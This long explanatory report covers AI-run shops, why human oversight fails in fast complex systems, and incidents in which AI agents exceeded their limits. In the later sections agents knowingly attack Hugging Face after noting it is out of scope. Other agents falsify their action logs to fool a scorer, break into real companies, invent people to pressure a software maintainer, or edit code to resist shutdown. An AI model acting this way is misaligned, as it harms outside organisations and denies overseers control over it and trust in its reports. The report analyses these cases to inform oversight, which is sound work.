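AI could also manage a business while people do the physical work. Anthropic has been trying this since 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by giving them businesses to run.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial. For about a month, the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office that consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claude.

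Claude was good at finding suppliers, even for unusual requests such as Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused orders for harmful items. It was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it asked customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it said it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. The largest loss came from a craze for tungsten cubes, which it sold for less than it had paid.

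At one point Claude also claimed to be a person and told customers it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what caused this.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company switched to newer Claude models and gave them better tools. The agent could see what each item had cost and check suppliers' prices in a web browser, though it still had to ask a person before buying anything. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making the agent look up prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer.

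Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI boss, which helped much less. The boss cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied. The two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Neither objected when an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price. US law has banned such contracts since 1958, and another employee had to tell the agents that it was illegal. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support", both to stack shelves and to get them out of trouble.

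Staff caused much of this trouble by deliberately testing the agents, so there might have been fewer problems in an ordinary shop. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Andon Labs expanded from the vending machine to shops and cafés within a year. In San Francisco, the company opened Andon Market, where an AI manager called Luna, running on Claude, has a corporate credit card and human employees.

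By September 2026, Luna had $60,000 left of the $100,000 it started with. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found no other customers when he arrived and little he considered useful. He wrote that people still had to approve Luna's decisions and that the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Luna tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers, while the clerks do the physical work. It also mistook an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and kept asking a clerk to remove it. The clerk called Luna a "decent manager" because it is flexible about time off, but said it was almost as if he were running the store himself.

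In August, Luna, an AI store manager, fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder. The AI running a café in Stockholm has struggled with the physical side of the business. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays Andon Labs' account that the AI ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode.

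Luna's losses alone don't prove that AI manages badly, because many new shops lose money and Andon Labs did not open a second shop with a human manager for comparison. But businesses that AI systems invent themselves have done no better so far. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems come up with business ideas and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Eight of the businesses it lists, including one that prints funeral programmes, had made 11 sales between them, and each had lost between $18 and $503.

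### The work that remains

Fixed automation does the repetitive work in industry, such as welding identical cars or holding a tank at a set temperature. AI directs some work that varies, mainly driving vehicles and choosing the settings at a few industrial plants, and it can manage parts of a small business if people watch it. People still do most repairs, handle awkward objects and deal with whatever the designers did not expect.

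These jobs are hard to eliminate even when they take up little time. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile where robots do 99% of a task. Someone still has to be at the mine, ready to do the other 1%. Similarly, someone has to go to the telephone poles and crawl spaces where cables need replacing. A company that automates 99% of the work may therefore keep far more than 1% of its staff.

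## Why does human oversight fail in fast, complex processes?

Automation still leaves people to supervise the machines, which is harder than it looks. A supervisor may be too slow, have too much to check or be out of practice. Parts of the process may affect each other in ways nobody planned for, and some mistakes spread too far to contain before anyone notices them. These problems can occur without AI, and the best evidence about them comes from older, simpler machines.

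### Machines that act before people can respond

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people had been too quick to dismiss Samuel Butler's warning about machines. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Many people assumed that they could always change what a machine was doing because they had built it. Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine eventually, but he thought they might understand it too late to intervene, just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop the car.

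Wiener's evidence included a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the man who had written it. It was still clumsy at finishing off an opponent, so Wiener was not claiming that machines were cleverer than people in general, but oversight fails if a machine does its task faster than people can follow.

A supervisor who can stop a machine also needs to know what it is doing. Wiener compared the lack of this knowledge to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles work but patients cannot stand because they cannot feel where their limbs are.

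Oversight can fail even when a machine is not fast by everyday standards. Wiener imagined a bottle factory set to produce as much as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he should have stopped production. The damage is roughly the harm a process does per minute multiplied by the minutes people take to notice a problem, identify it and act. The instrument in the Toronto dye experiment took about 15 minutes per sample, so a supervisor who took 45 minutes to react would have lost three samples. The same delay at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million.

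Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated what went wrong on 1 August 2012 and published its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

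In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody double-checked. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting still switched on Power Peg. That function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, so the function no longer stopped when an order was complete.

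The timeline below combines the SEC's findings with New York Stock Exchange trading volumes that Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced reported from a *New York Times* analysis.

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 8:01 | Knight's system begins e-mailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 of these messages before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without stopping. |
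| First minute | Trading on the exchange is 12% above its recent average. |
| Third minute | Trading is 116% above average. Within minutes of the opening, the exchange contacts Knight. |
| 9:58 | The excess peaks, with trading at about six times its usual level. |
| 10:15 | Trading is almost back to normal. |

Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell which one the position came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. While looking for the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made things worse by switching on Power Peg on those servers too. By the end, 212 customer orders had turned into 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

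Slow human reactions were only part of the problem. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If these grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second, and an automatic stop could have ended the incident there. Traders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that firms like Knight normally had such a stop. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

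Knight's router was ordinary software, not AI, and the firm could at least sell the unwanted shares at a loss. Automatic stops also suit trading especially well because money is easy to count. A laboratory can set similar limits on temperature or volume, but it cannot easily program a machine to stop when a result is dangerous for a reason nobody anticipated.

### Too much to review

GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots tested roughly 36,000 recipes in Boston. If one person spent five minutes reviewing each recipe, the work would take 3,000 hours, or 75 forty-hour weeks. A team of 75 could finish in a week, but few laboratories would hire that many reviewers after automating their experiments.

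A reviewer could save time by checking a random 1% of the recipes, which means reading 360 of them in 30 hours. This is a good way to find common faults, because a fault in one recipe in twenty would almost certainly appear several times in the sample. But if only 36 of the 36,000 recipes were dangerous, the sample would have just a 30% chance of including even one. A reviewer who found nothing wrong in all 360 could be 95% confident only that the whole set contained fewer than about 300 bad recipes.

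A reviewer can do much better by knowing how mistakes cluster. When GPT-5 mixed up its units, it spoiled a whole plate, so 40 hours spent reading one recipe from each of the 480 plates would have caught the error. Picking five plates at random and reading everything on them would have had only a 2% chance of including either of the two known faulty plates.

Software can also do the first round of checking. If 36 of the 36,000 recipes were dangerous, a program that catches 95% of dangerous recipes and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones would flag about 750, of which 34 would be dangerous. A person could review those in 63 hours, compared with 3,000 hours for all the recipes. Two dangerous recipes would still get through, and the reviewer would have to stay alert through more than 20 false alarms for every real one.

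Real checkers also tend to miss the errors their makers did not think of, rather than missing errors at random. Ginkgo's program checked whether the robots could dispense a plate, so it missed GPT-5's unit error. A second AI might be more flexible, but if it runs on the same model as the first, it may have the same blind spots, as Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and its AI boss did. An agent that tried to hide its mistakes would make any of these methods less reliable.

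None of this mattered much in Boston, where a bad recipe usually just wasted a well, but it matters much more when a single bad item, such as a batch of a drug, can hurt someone.

The arithmetic also holds only if the reviewer pays attention the whole time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching something for more than about half an hour if very little happened. Making people keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Knight's staff had even less reason to notice their 97 e-mails, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

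### Operators who no longer practise

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote a short paper about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. It reviews other people's studies and is still the best account of what goes wrong when people supervise a machine that rarely needs intervention.

An engineer who distrusts human operators automates as much as possible and leaves the operators whatever is too hard to automate. Usually this means watching the controls and taking over in an emergency. Taking over takes skill. Experienced operators make only a few adjustments when they move a process from one level to another, and the output settles quickly, while inexperienced operators overshoot, correct too far the other way and overshoot again. An experienced operator who has spent a few years only watching can lose this timing and perform like an inexperienced one.

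Knowledge fades in a similar way. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience.

The operator also has to take over in an emergency, with no time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. The automatic controls may have made things worse by hiding the fault. If a pump slowly weakens, for instance, the controller can open a valve further to compensate, and the readings look normal until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge therefore argued that automatic systems should fail obviously.

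The crash of Air France Flight 447 fits this account closely. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but one of the pilots had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, stalled, losing lift, and began to fall. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They also criticised how the aircraft presented information about the stall, so lack of practice was only part of the cause.

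Bainbridge's main remedy was practice. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that is too risky. But simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so for extreme situations she recommended teaching general strategies instead of set responses to specific emergencies. She thought practice would not be enough for failures that take only seconds. In her view, a process that can fail this quickly needs a reliable automatic response, and engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

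Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at dealing with faults. A manager who sees that an AI system has run a plant for two years without trouble might cut the training budget, which is the opposite of what Bainbridge recommends.

She also noticed a difficulty that applies directly to AI. If a computer makes decisions because it is faster and can weigh more factors than a person, the person cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is not clear that the same judgement is good enough to assess the results. The alternative is to make the computer decide slowly, by methods the operator can follow, which gives up some of the efficiency it was bought for.

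### Faults that combine

Even a well-trained operator can struggle when several small faults combine. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents from such combinations are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that a problem spreads before anyone can interrupt it.

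A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecture is cancelled, people can rearrange their week. A nuclear power station is complex and tightly coupled. In 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let out cooling water. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Other instruments also misled them into thinking the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

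Perrow did not think more safety devices would necessarily help, since each one adds another part that can interact with the rest. He also thought these systems make contradictory demands on the people who run them. People on the spot need to investigate and improvise because the systems are complex, but tight coupling leaves no time for that and requires them to follow a plan strictly.

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents show how human oversight can fail with two trained pilots at the controls. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down if a sensor showed that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

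On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta overstated the plane's angle to the oncoming air by about 20 degrees. In response, software called MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so they had no way to know that a single piece of software was repeatedly pushing the nose down.

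By 10 March 2019, pilots had heard about MCAS. When a sensor failed that day on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, the crew switched off the motor that moved the tail, as Boeing had advised. They then had to move the tail with a hand wheel, which gets harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was going too fast for the crew to turn it. The motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

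Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise this kind of fault and respond within about four seconds. It had not tested how they would react to all the alarms that a bad sensor could set off at once.

These accidents don't prove Perrow right that accidents are inevitable in such systems. Relying on one sensor was a plain design mistake that engineers had known how to avoid for decades. Researchers led by Todd La Porte at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled, and found remarkably few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backup systems and crews in which junior members could stop an operation. Perrow's theory is hard to test against such cases because there is no agreed measure of complexity, and a system with no accidents so far may only have been lucky. The theory is more useful for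 identifying where oversight will be difficult than for predicting disaster.

AI may make hidden interactions harder to find in advance. MCAS followed the same rule on every flight, so engineers could have checked the ways it could fail one by one. AutoDNA's agents in Shanghai write new code for each request, and once moved an experiment to a different heater because another user needed the first. The move was sensible, but when agents make changes like these, a laboratory can end up running combinations of machines and procedures that no engineer has tested.

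### Products nobody can recall

After the Ethiopian crash, regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors, among other repairs, and US regulators cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. By then 346 people had died, but the repairs protected later passengers. Boeing knew how many aircraft it had sold and where they were, and none of them could make more aircraft.

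A product that reproduces is much harder to withdraw than one that doesn't. A manufacturer recalling a car part can use serial numbers to track which parts have been returned, but organisms have none, and any that are missed can reproduce and replace those that were removed.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and others, 2024), published in *Science* and accompanied by a technical report of about 300 pages, warns about one such product, the mirror bacterium, which does not exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and life almost always uses just one. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by their shape and might fail to recognise such an organism (The Straits Times, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*). If one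 escaped, it might survive and spread, with serious consequences for people, animals, plants and the environment.

Much of this is uncertain. Mirror bacteria would start at a disadvantage because they could use fewer nutrients, and the case against them rests on established biology and experiments with existing organisms. But several of the scientists had seen making a mirror organism as a long-term goal and changed their minds after analysing the risks themselves. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, also call the risks uncertain and conclude that it is best not to find out.

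There is still time to decide. In December 2024, the scientists thought the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of ten to 30 years.

The warning is about what people might make with or without AI, although The Straits Times notes that progress in AI is bringing this closer. It matters for oversight because almost everything described above assumes that people can repair the damage once they understand it. If a living product spreads, a supervisor who understood the problem perfectly an hour after its release might still be unable to do anything about it. Even slow spread can be permanent, as with a weed that takes ten years to cross a country. A laboratory that can make such things therefore needs its checks before production, when nobody has yet seen any harm and the pressure to continue may be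 strongest.

### Why automation has often made things safer

Automation has a good safety record in some of the industries where Bainbridge and Perrow saw problems. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022 it was one for every 13.7 million, which makes flying about 39 times safer, even though the later period includes both 737 MAX crashes. Automation is only part of the reason, because engines, weather forecasts and training also improved. Modern aircraft warn pilots who are about to hit a mountain or another aircraft, and autopilots don't get tired on long flights. Many chemical plants and power stations have automatic shutdown systems that act within seconds, before an operator could finish reading the alarms.

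So human oversight of fast machines can work. Flying had several advantages, though, that a new autonomous process may not have.

An airliner landing today does much the same thing as one landing thirty years ago, on a runway built to a standard pattern, so engineers can list most of what might go wrong. That is harder for a laboratory looking for new materials, because it is trying to do something nobody has done before.

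Manufacturers also test a new aircraft for years before it carries passengers, then keep much of the design unchanged for decades. This gives rare faults time to appear and pilots time to learn how the aircraft behaves. The MAX's problem came from a new feature that Boeing had added to an old design and told pilots too little about. AI developers replace their models much more often. Anthropic's office shop switched AI models within its first year, and each change could introduce new mistakes as well as fix old ones.

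When an aircraft crashes, investigators recover its flight recorders, work out what happened and publish their findings, and regulators can make every airline act on them. After Air France 447, airlines gave pilots more training in recovering from stalls. Knight, by contrast, drew only a narrow lesson from an earlier failure. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate prices. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could also send out bad orders, and ten months later one of them did.

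AI developers can meet some of these conditions. They can keep detailed logs, leave a model unchanged while it runs a plant, and rehearse an emergency in simulation thousands of times, which no human crew could do. But as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate a fault they haven't imagined. Airlines also learned many of their lessons from crashes, which killed hundreds of people at a time but left others able to redesign the aircraft. After losing control of an AI system, people might not be able to correct it.

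## Do AI agents stay within the limits they are given?

In most tests AI agents stay within their limits, but in 2026 some broke into the computers of organisations unrelated to their tasks. All the serious cases happened on computer networks. The evidence about physical equipment comes from written tests and small experiments with robots.

An agent can overstep its limits for several reasons, which need different remedies. Suppose a chemist asks a laboratory agent to get as much product as possible from a reaction, and the agent heats a flammable solvent in an open flask. The agent may not have recognised the danger of fire, and only in that case would teaching it more chemistry prevent the fire. Or it may have known the danger but had no reason to avoid it, because the chemist had asked only for product. Rewording the goal would then help, but only if the agent follows instructions. Or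 the chemist may have forbidden open heating and the agent knowingly did it anyway. An agent that ignores an explicit ban needs a barrier it can't get past.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating what went wrong, and they reconstruct the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could redact confidential details.

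Each agent had to attack a practice program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its instructions said that no other route would count. According to the test's creators, the specified weakness does not work against 30 to 40% of the programs, and agents given one of these impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached some of its private code and database records.

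The agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored. They had already worked out the hidden text, but they expected an automated judge to read their records and reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't using such a judge, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they already had.

Wijk and colleagues could read the reasoning that the agents wrote out before acting, and many agents acknowledged in it that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Early reports had suggested that the agents didn't realise what they were doing. Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn’t trying to break things".

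This is the best evidence so far of AI agents knowingly exceeding their authority, although the impossible tasks clearly helped to provoke it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so no more than a few per cent took part. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. Testing the agents one at a time might have missed this, because many joined only after finding others already at work. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused outright, and another that vetoed a proposal to e-mail the owner of a private dataset. They found no agent that alerted a person, and at most six that considered it.

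Some agents also falsified entries in the record of their own actions, in about 7% of the transcripts. The entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, apparently meant to fool the automated judge rather than people, but a supervisor who relies on an agent's log has to assume that it is accurate. The investigators had a similar problem, because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse much of the material, which was far too long for people to read, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

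OpenAI could have prevented the attack. On 4 July, its agents' activity caused an outage on an internal server. The company paused several tests and replaced the server, which erased an earlier message board. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were leaving each other messages on the new server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced the behaviour back to May and called the incident as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) as of security.

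OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were running under reduced safeguards and that an internal research model was mostly responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is plausible, but it is the company's own assessment, and it gives little reassurance about research models, which developers run before those guardrails are in place.

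### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

The attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The earliest case dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the break-ins.

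Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Claude may never have come across a real system in most of those runs, so this rate doesn't measure how likely it is to attack one when it does.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but this was false because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests. The instructions were to break into a fictional company's network, with no limits on where to look. A model that attacked a real company was pursuing a badly specified goal with false information about its surroundings, so Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment.

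This explanation fits some of the runs better than others. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional one. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued the attack. In two of these, it first persuaded itself that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which was correct. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

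Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best but still went further before stopping than the company would want. It also warns against concluding much from three isolated cases.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in its own laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one security challenge by seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

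| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. A general security alarm drew attention to the behaviour after about three days, and AISI then shut everything down within an hour.

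AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to find out what the models could do, since the filters could have blocked their attempts. The 8% rate (10 of 122 runs) therefore shouldn't be taken as an estimate for ordinary users' sessions, where the filters are on.

Even for unfiltered models, 8% is not a dependable rate. The runs all used one difficult challenge, and in some of them a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it is unsure whether they believed the people they contacted were real. The result is therefore weaker evidence of knowing disobedience than the Hugging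 Face attack, but it does show that a model may deceive people to complete a task without anyone asking it to. A badly set task can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because some misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

The missing filters matter less for a laboratory or a factory, because such filters are designed to block requests that look like cyberattacks, not to catch an agent that runs a reactor ten degrees above its permitted temperature. An operator who wants to know how an agent will behave when no filter applies may learn more from AISI's result than from the model's record in public use.

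### Can language models recognise a dangerous experiment?

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 19 models could spot laboratory hazards, using 765 multiple-choice questions, some with pictures, and 404 realistic scenarios. In one scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers, and the model has to list the risks that remain even if nobody makes a mistake.

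GPT-4o did best on the text-only multiple-choice questions, with 86.55%. The scenarios were harder. GPT-4o-mini was the best at identifying hazards in them, with 67.85%, partly because it wrote longer lists. When Zhou and colleagues made every model name the same number of hazards, GPT-4o overtook it. The models averaged about 70% on the most common hazards but 53% on the dangers of using equipment or materials improperly. They tended to focus on one dramatic risk and leave out others. They were better at predicting what would happen if something went wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.85% on that task.

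The scenario scores are more relevant to an autonomous laboratory, where nobody gives the agent four options that include the right answer. The models tested date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. The test also measures only whether a model can name a danger. A high score would not show that a model acts on what it recognises, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face could say that the attack was out of bounds.

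Models also misjudge commands intended for robots. In a study reported by Lindahl (2025), every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The researchers gave the models a list of tasks and asked whether each was acceptable and feasible, according to PsyPost, but no robot carried out the commands. Several models rated it acceptable for a robot to take away someone's wheelchair or cane. If an ordinary user made such a request, the user would be setting a bad goal and the model would have failed to detect the danger.

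*Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes language models controlling two different robots. The models sometimes failed to follow instructions, and small changes in wording had large effects. An agent can therefore break a rule by misreading it, even if it has no bad goal and does not detect the violation.

### A robot dog and its stop button

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky behaviour in AI, tested whether a language model would let someone switch off a robot. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, the model had to patrol a room with a robot dog, steering it using its camera. When the model saw a person press a large red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for instance by changing the relevant code. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the real dog and in 52 of 100 simulated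 ones. Ten trials are too few to tell whether the model resisted less often with the real dog than in simulation.

The model was told to "patrol the room", a task it could not finish if it was switched off. Without an instruction to put shutdown first, keeping the robot dog running is a fairly literal reading of that task. Palisade found that an explicit instruction to allow shutdown made resistance less common, but the model still resisted in some simulated trials, and those cases are harder to attribute to a badly specified goal.

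Larger experiments on computers give a mixed answer. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials, despite an explicit instruction to allow it. Results varied greatly between models and also depended on how the instruction was worded. A replication published by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, found the same behaviour in the model o4-mini. Once the instructions clearly gave shutdown the highest priority, the model complied in all of the next 100 trials. Much of the resistance may therefore come from instructions that don't make clear which goal matters more. However, one model's compliance in one setup is weak evidence that others will comply, and someone who needs to stop a system in an emergency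 can't first check how its instructions were worded.

The dog's button also worked through software that the model could edit. A switch that cuts power to the motors would not have this weakness, and Barez (2026) argues in *AI robots can go rogue* for physical brakes that are independent of the AI. Making robots stop more readily has a drawback, because Steinberg and Gal (2026) found in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* that false safety warnings can stop robots when nothing is wrong.

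### Would the same thing happen with machines?

No agent damaged a machine or injured anyone in these incidents. The agents took passwords and data, ran code on other people's computers and tried to deceive people. The nearest physical equivalent, the robot dog, was a staged test in one room. We therefore still do not know how often an agent running real equipment would knowingly exceed its authority.

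Physical equipment is probably harder for AI agents to misuse than computer systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could make many attempts using few resources, and hundreds of them could work at once. A laboratory instrument that takes fifteen minutes per sample allows only four attempts an hour, however many agents share it, and each attempt uses up material that someone has to replace. A plant can also have relief valves and cut-outs that software cannot change. The robots described earlier show that an agent attempting a complicated manual task would probably drop what it was handling.

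An agent in charge of a machine, however, already has access to it. The agents in July had to get through other people's security, whereas a laboratory agent with permission to set the temperature may exceed its authority just by entering a higher number. Equipment that enforces the limit will reject the command, but a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions, as the test rules did in July, depends on the agent choosing to obey. Breaking into computers can also affect physical equipment. In December 2015, human attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by getting into the grid operators' computers.

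Mythos 5's mistake about the date may be the most worrying precedent for physical work. Developers commonly train and test robots in simulators, and a software agent gets much the same kind of sensor readings and camera images from a real plant as from a simulated one. An agent that mistakes a real plant for a simulation could take a risk it would otherwise have refused. Telling every agent that its surroundings are real would not solve this problem, because developers also say this in tests, and Anthropic's models had been told that their surroundings were not real when they were.

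## Why might people not stop a process they could still stop?

Once AISI noticed that its agents were acting against real people, it shut them all down within an hour. Nobody outside the test needed those agents, so stopping them caused very little disruption. A country that got its food, electricity and income from automated companies would find it much harder to shut them down, even if every off switch worked.

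Several researchers argue that people could drift into leaving a process running when they could still stop it, even if no AI system rebels. No economy has yet run without people, so these researchers rely on scenarios about the future and comparisons with the past.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published a story about companies that gradually stop needing people (Critch, 2021, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*).

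It begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to managers, who soon let it direct their staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it. Similar software takes over engineering. Within a few years, many companies have replaced all their workers with software and robots, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

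The automated companies increasingly trade with one another because they can negotiate faster that way. If two of them can agree on a contract in a minute, while a company with human lawyers takes two days, an automated builder may buy steel from an automated steelmaker even at a slightly higher price. Eventually the automated companies together supply everything they need to build and run more machines, and they can operate without buying from anyone else. Critch calls this network the production web.

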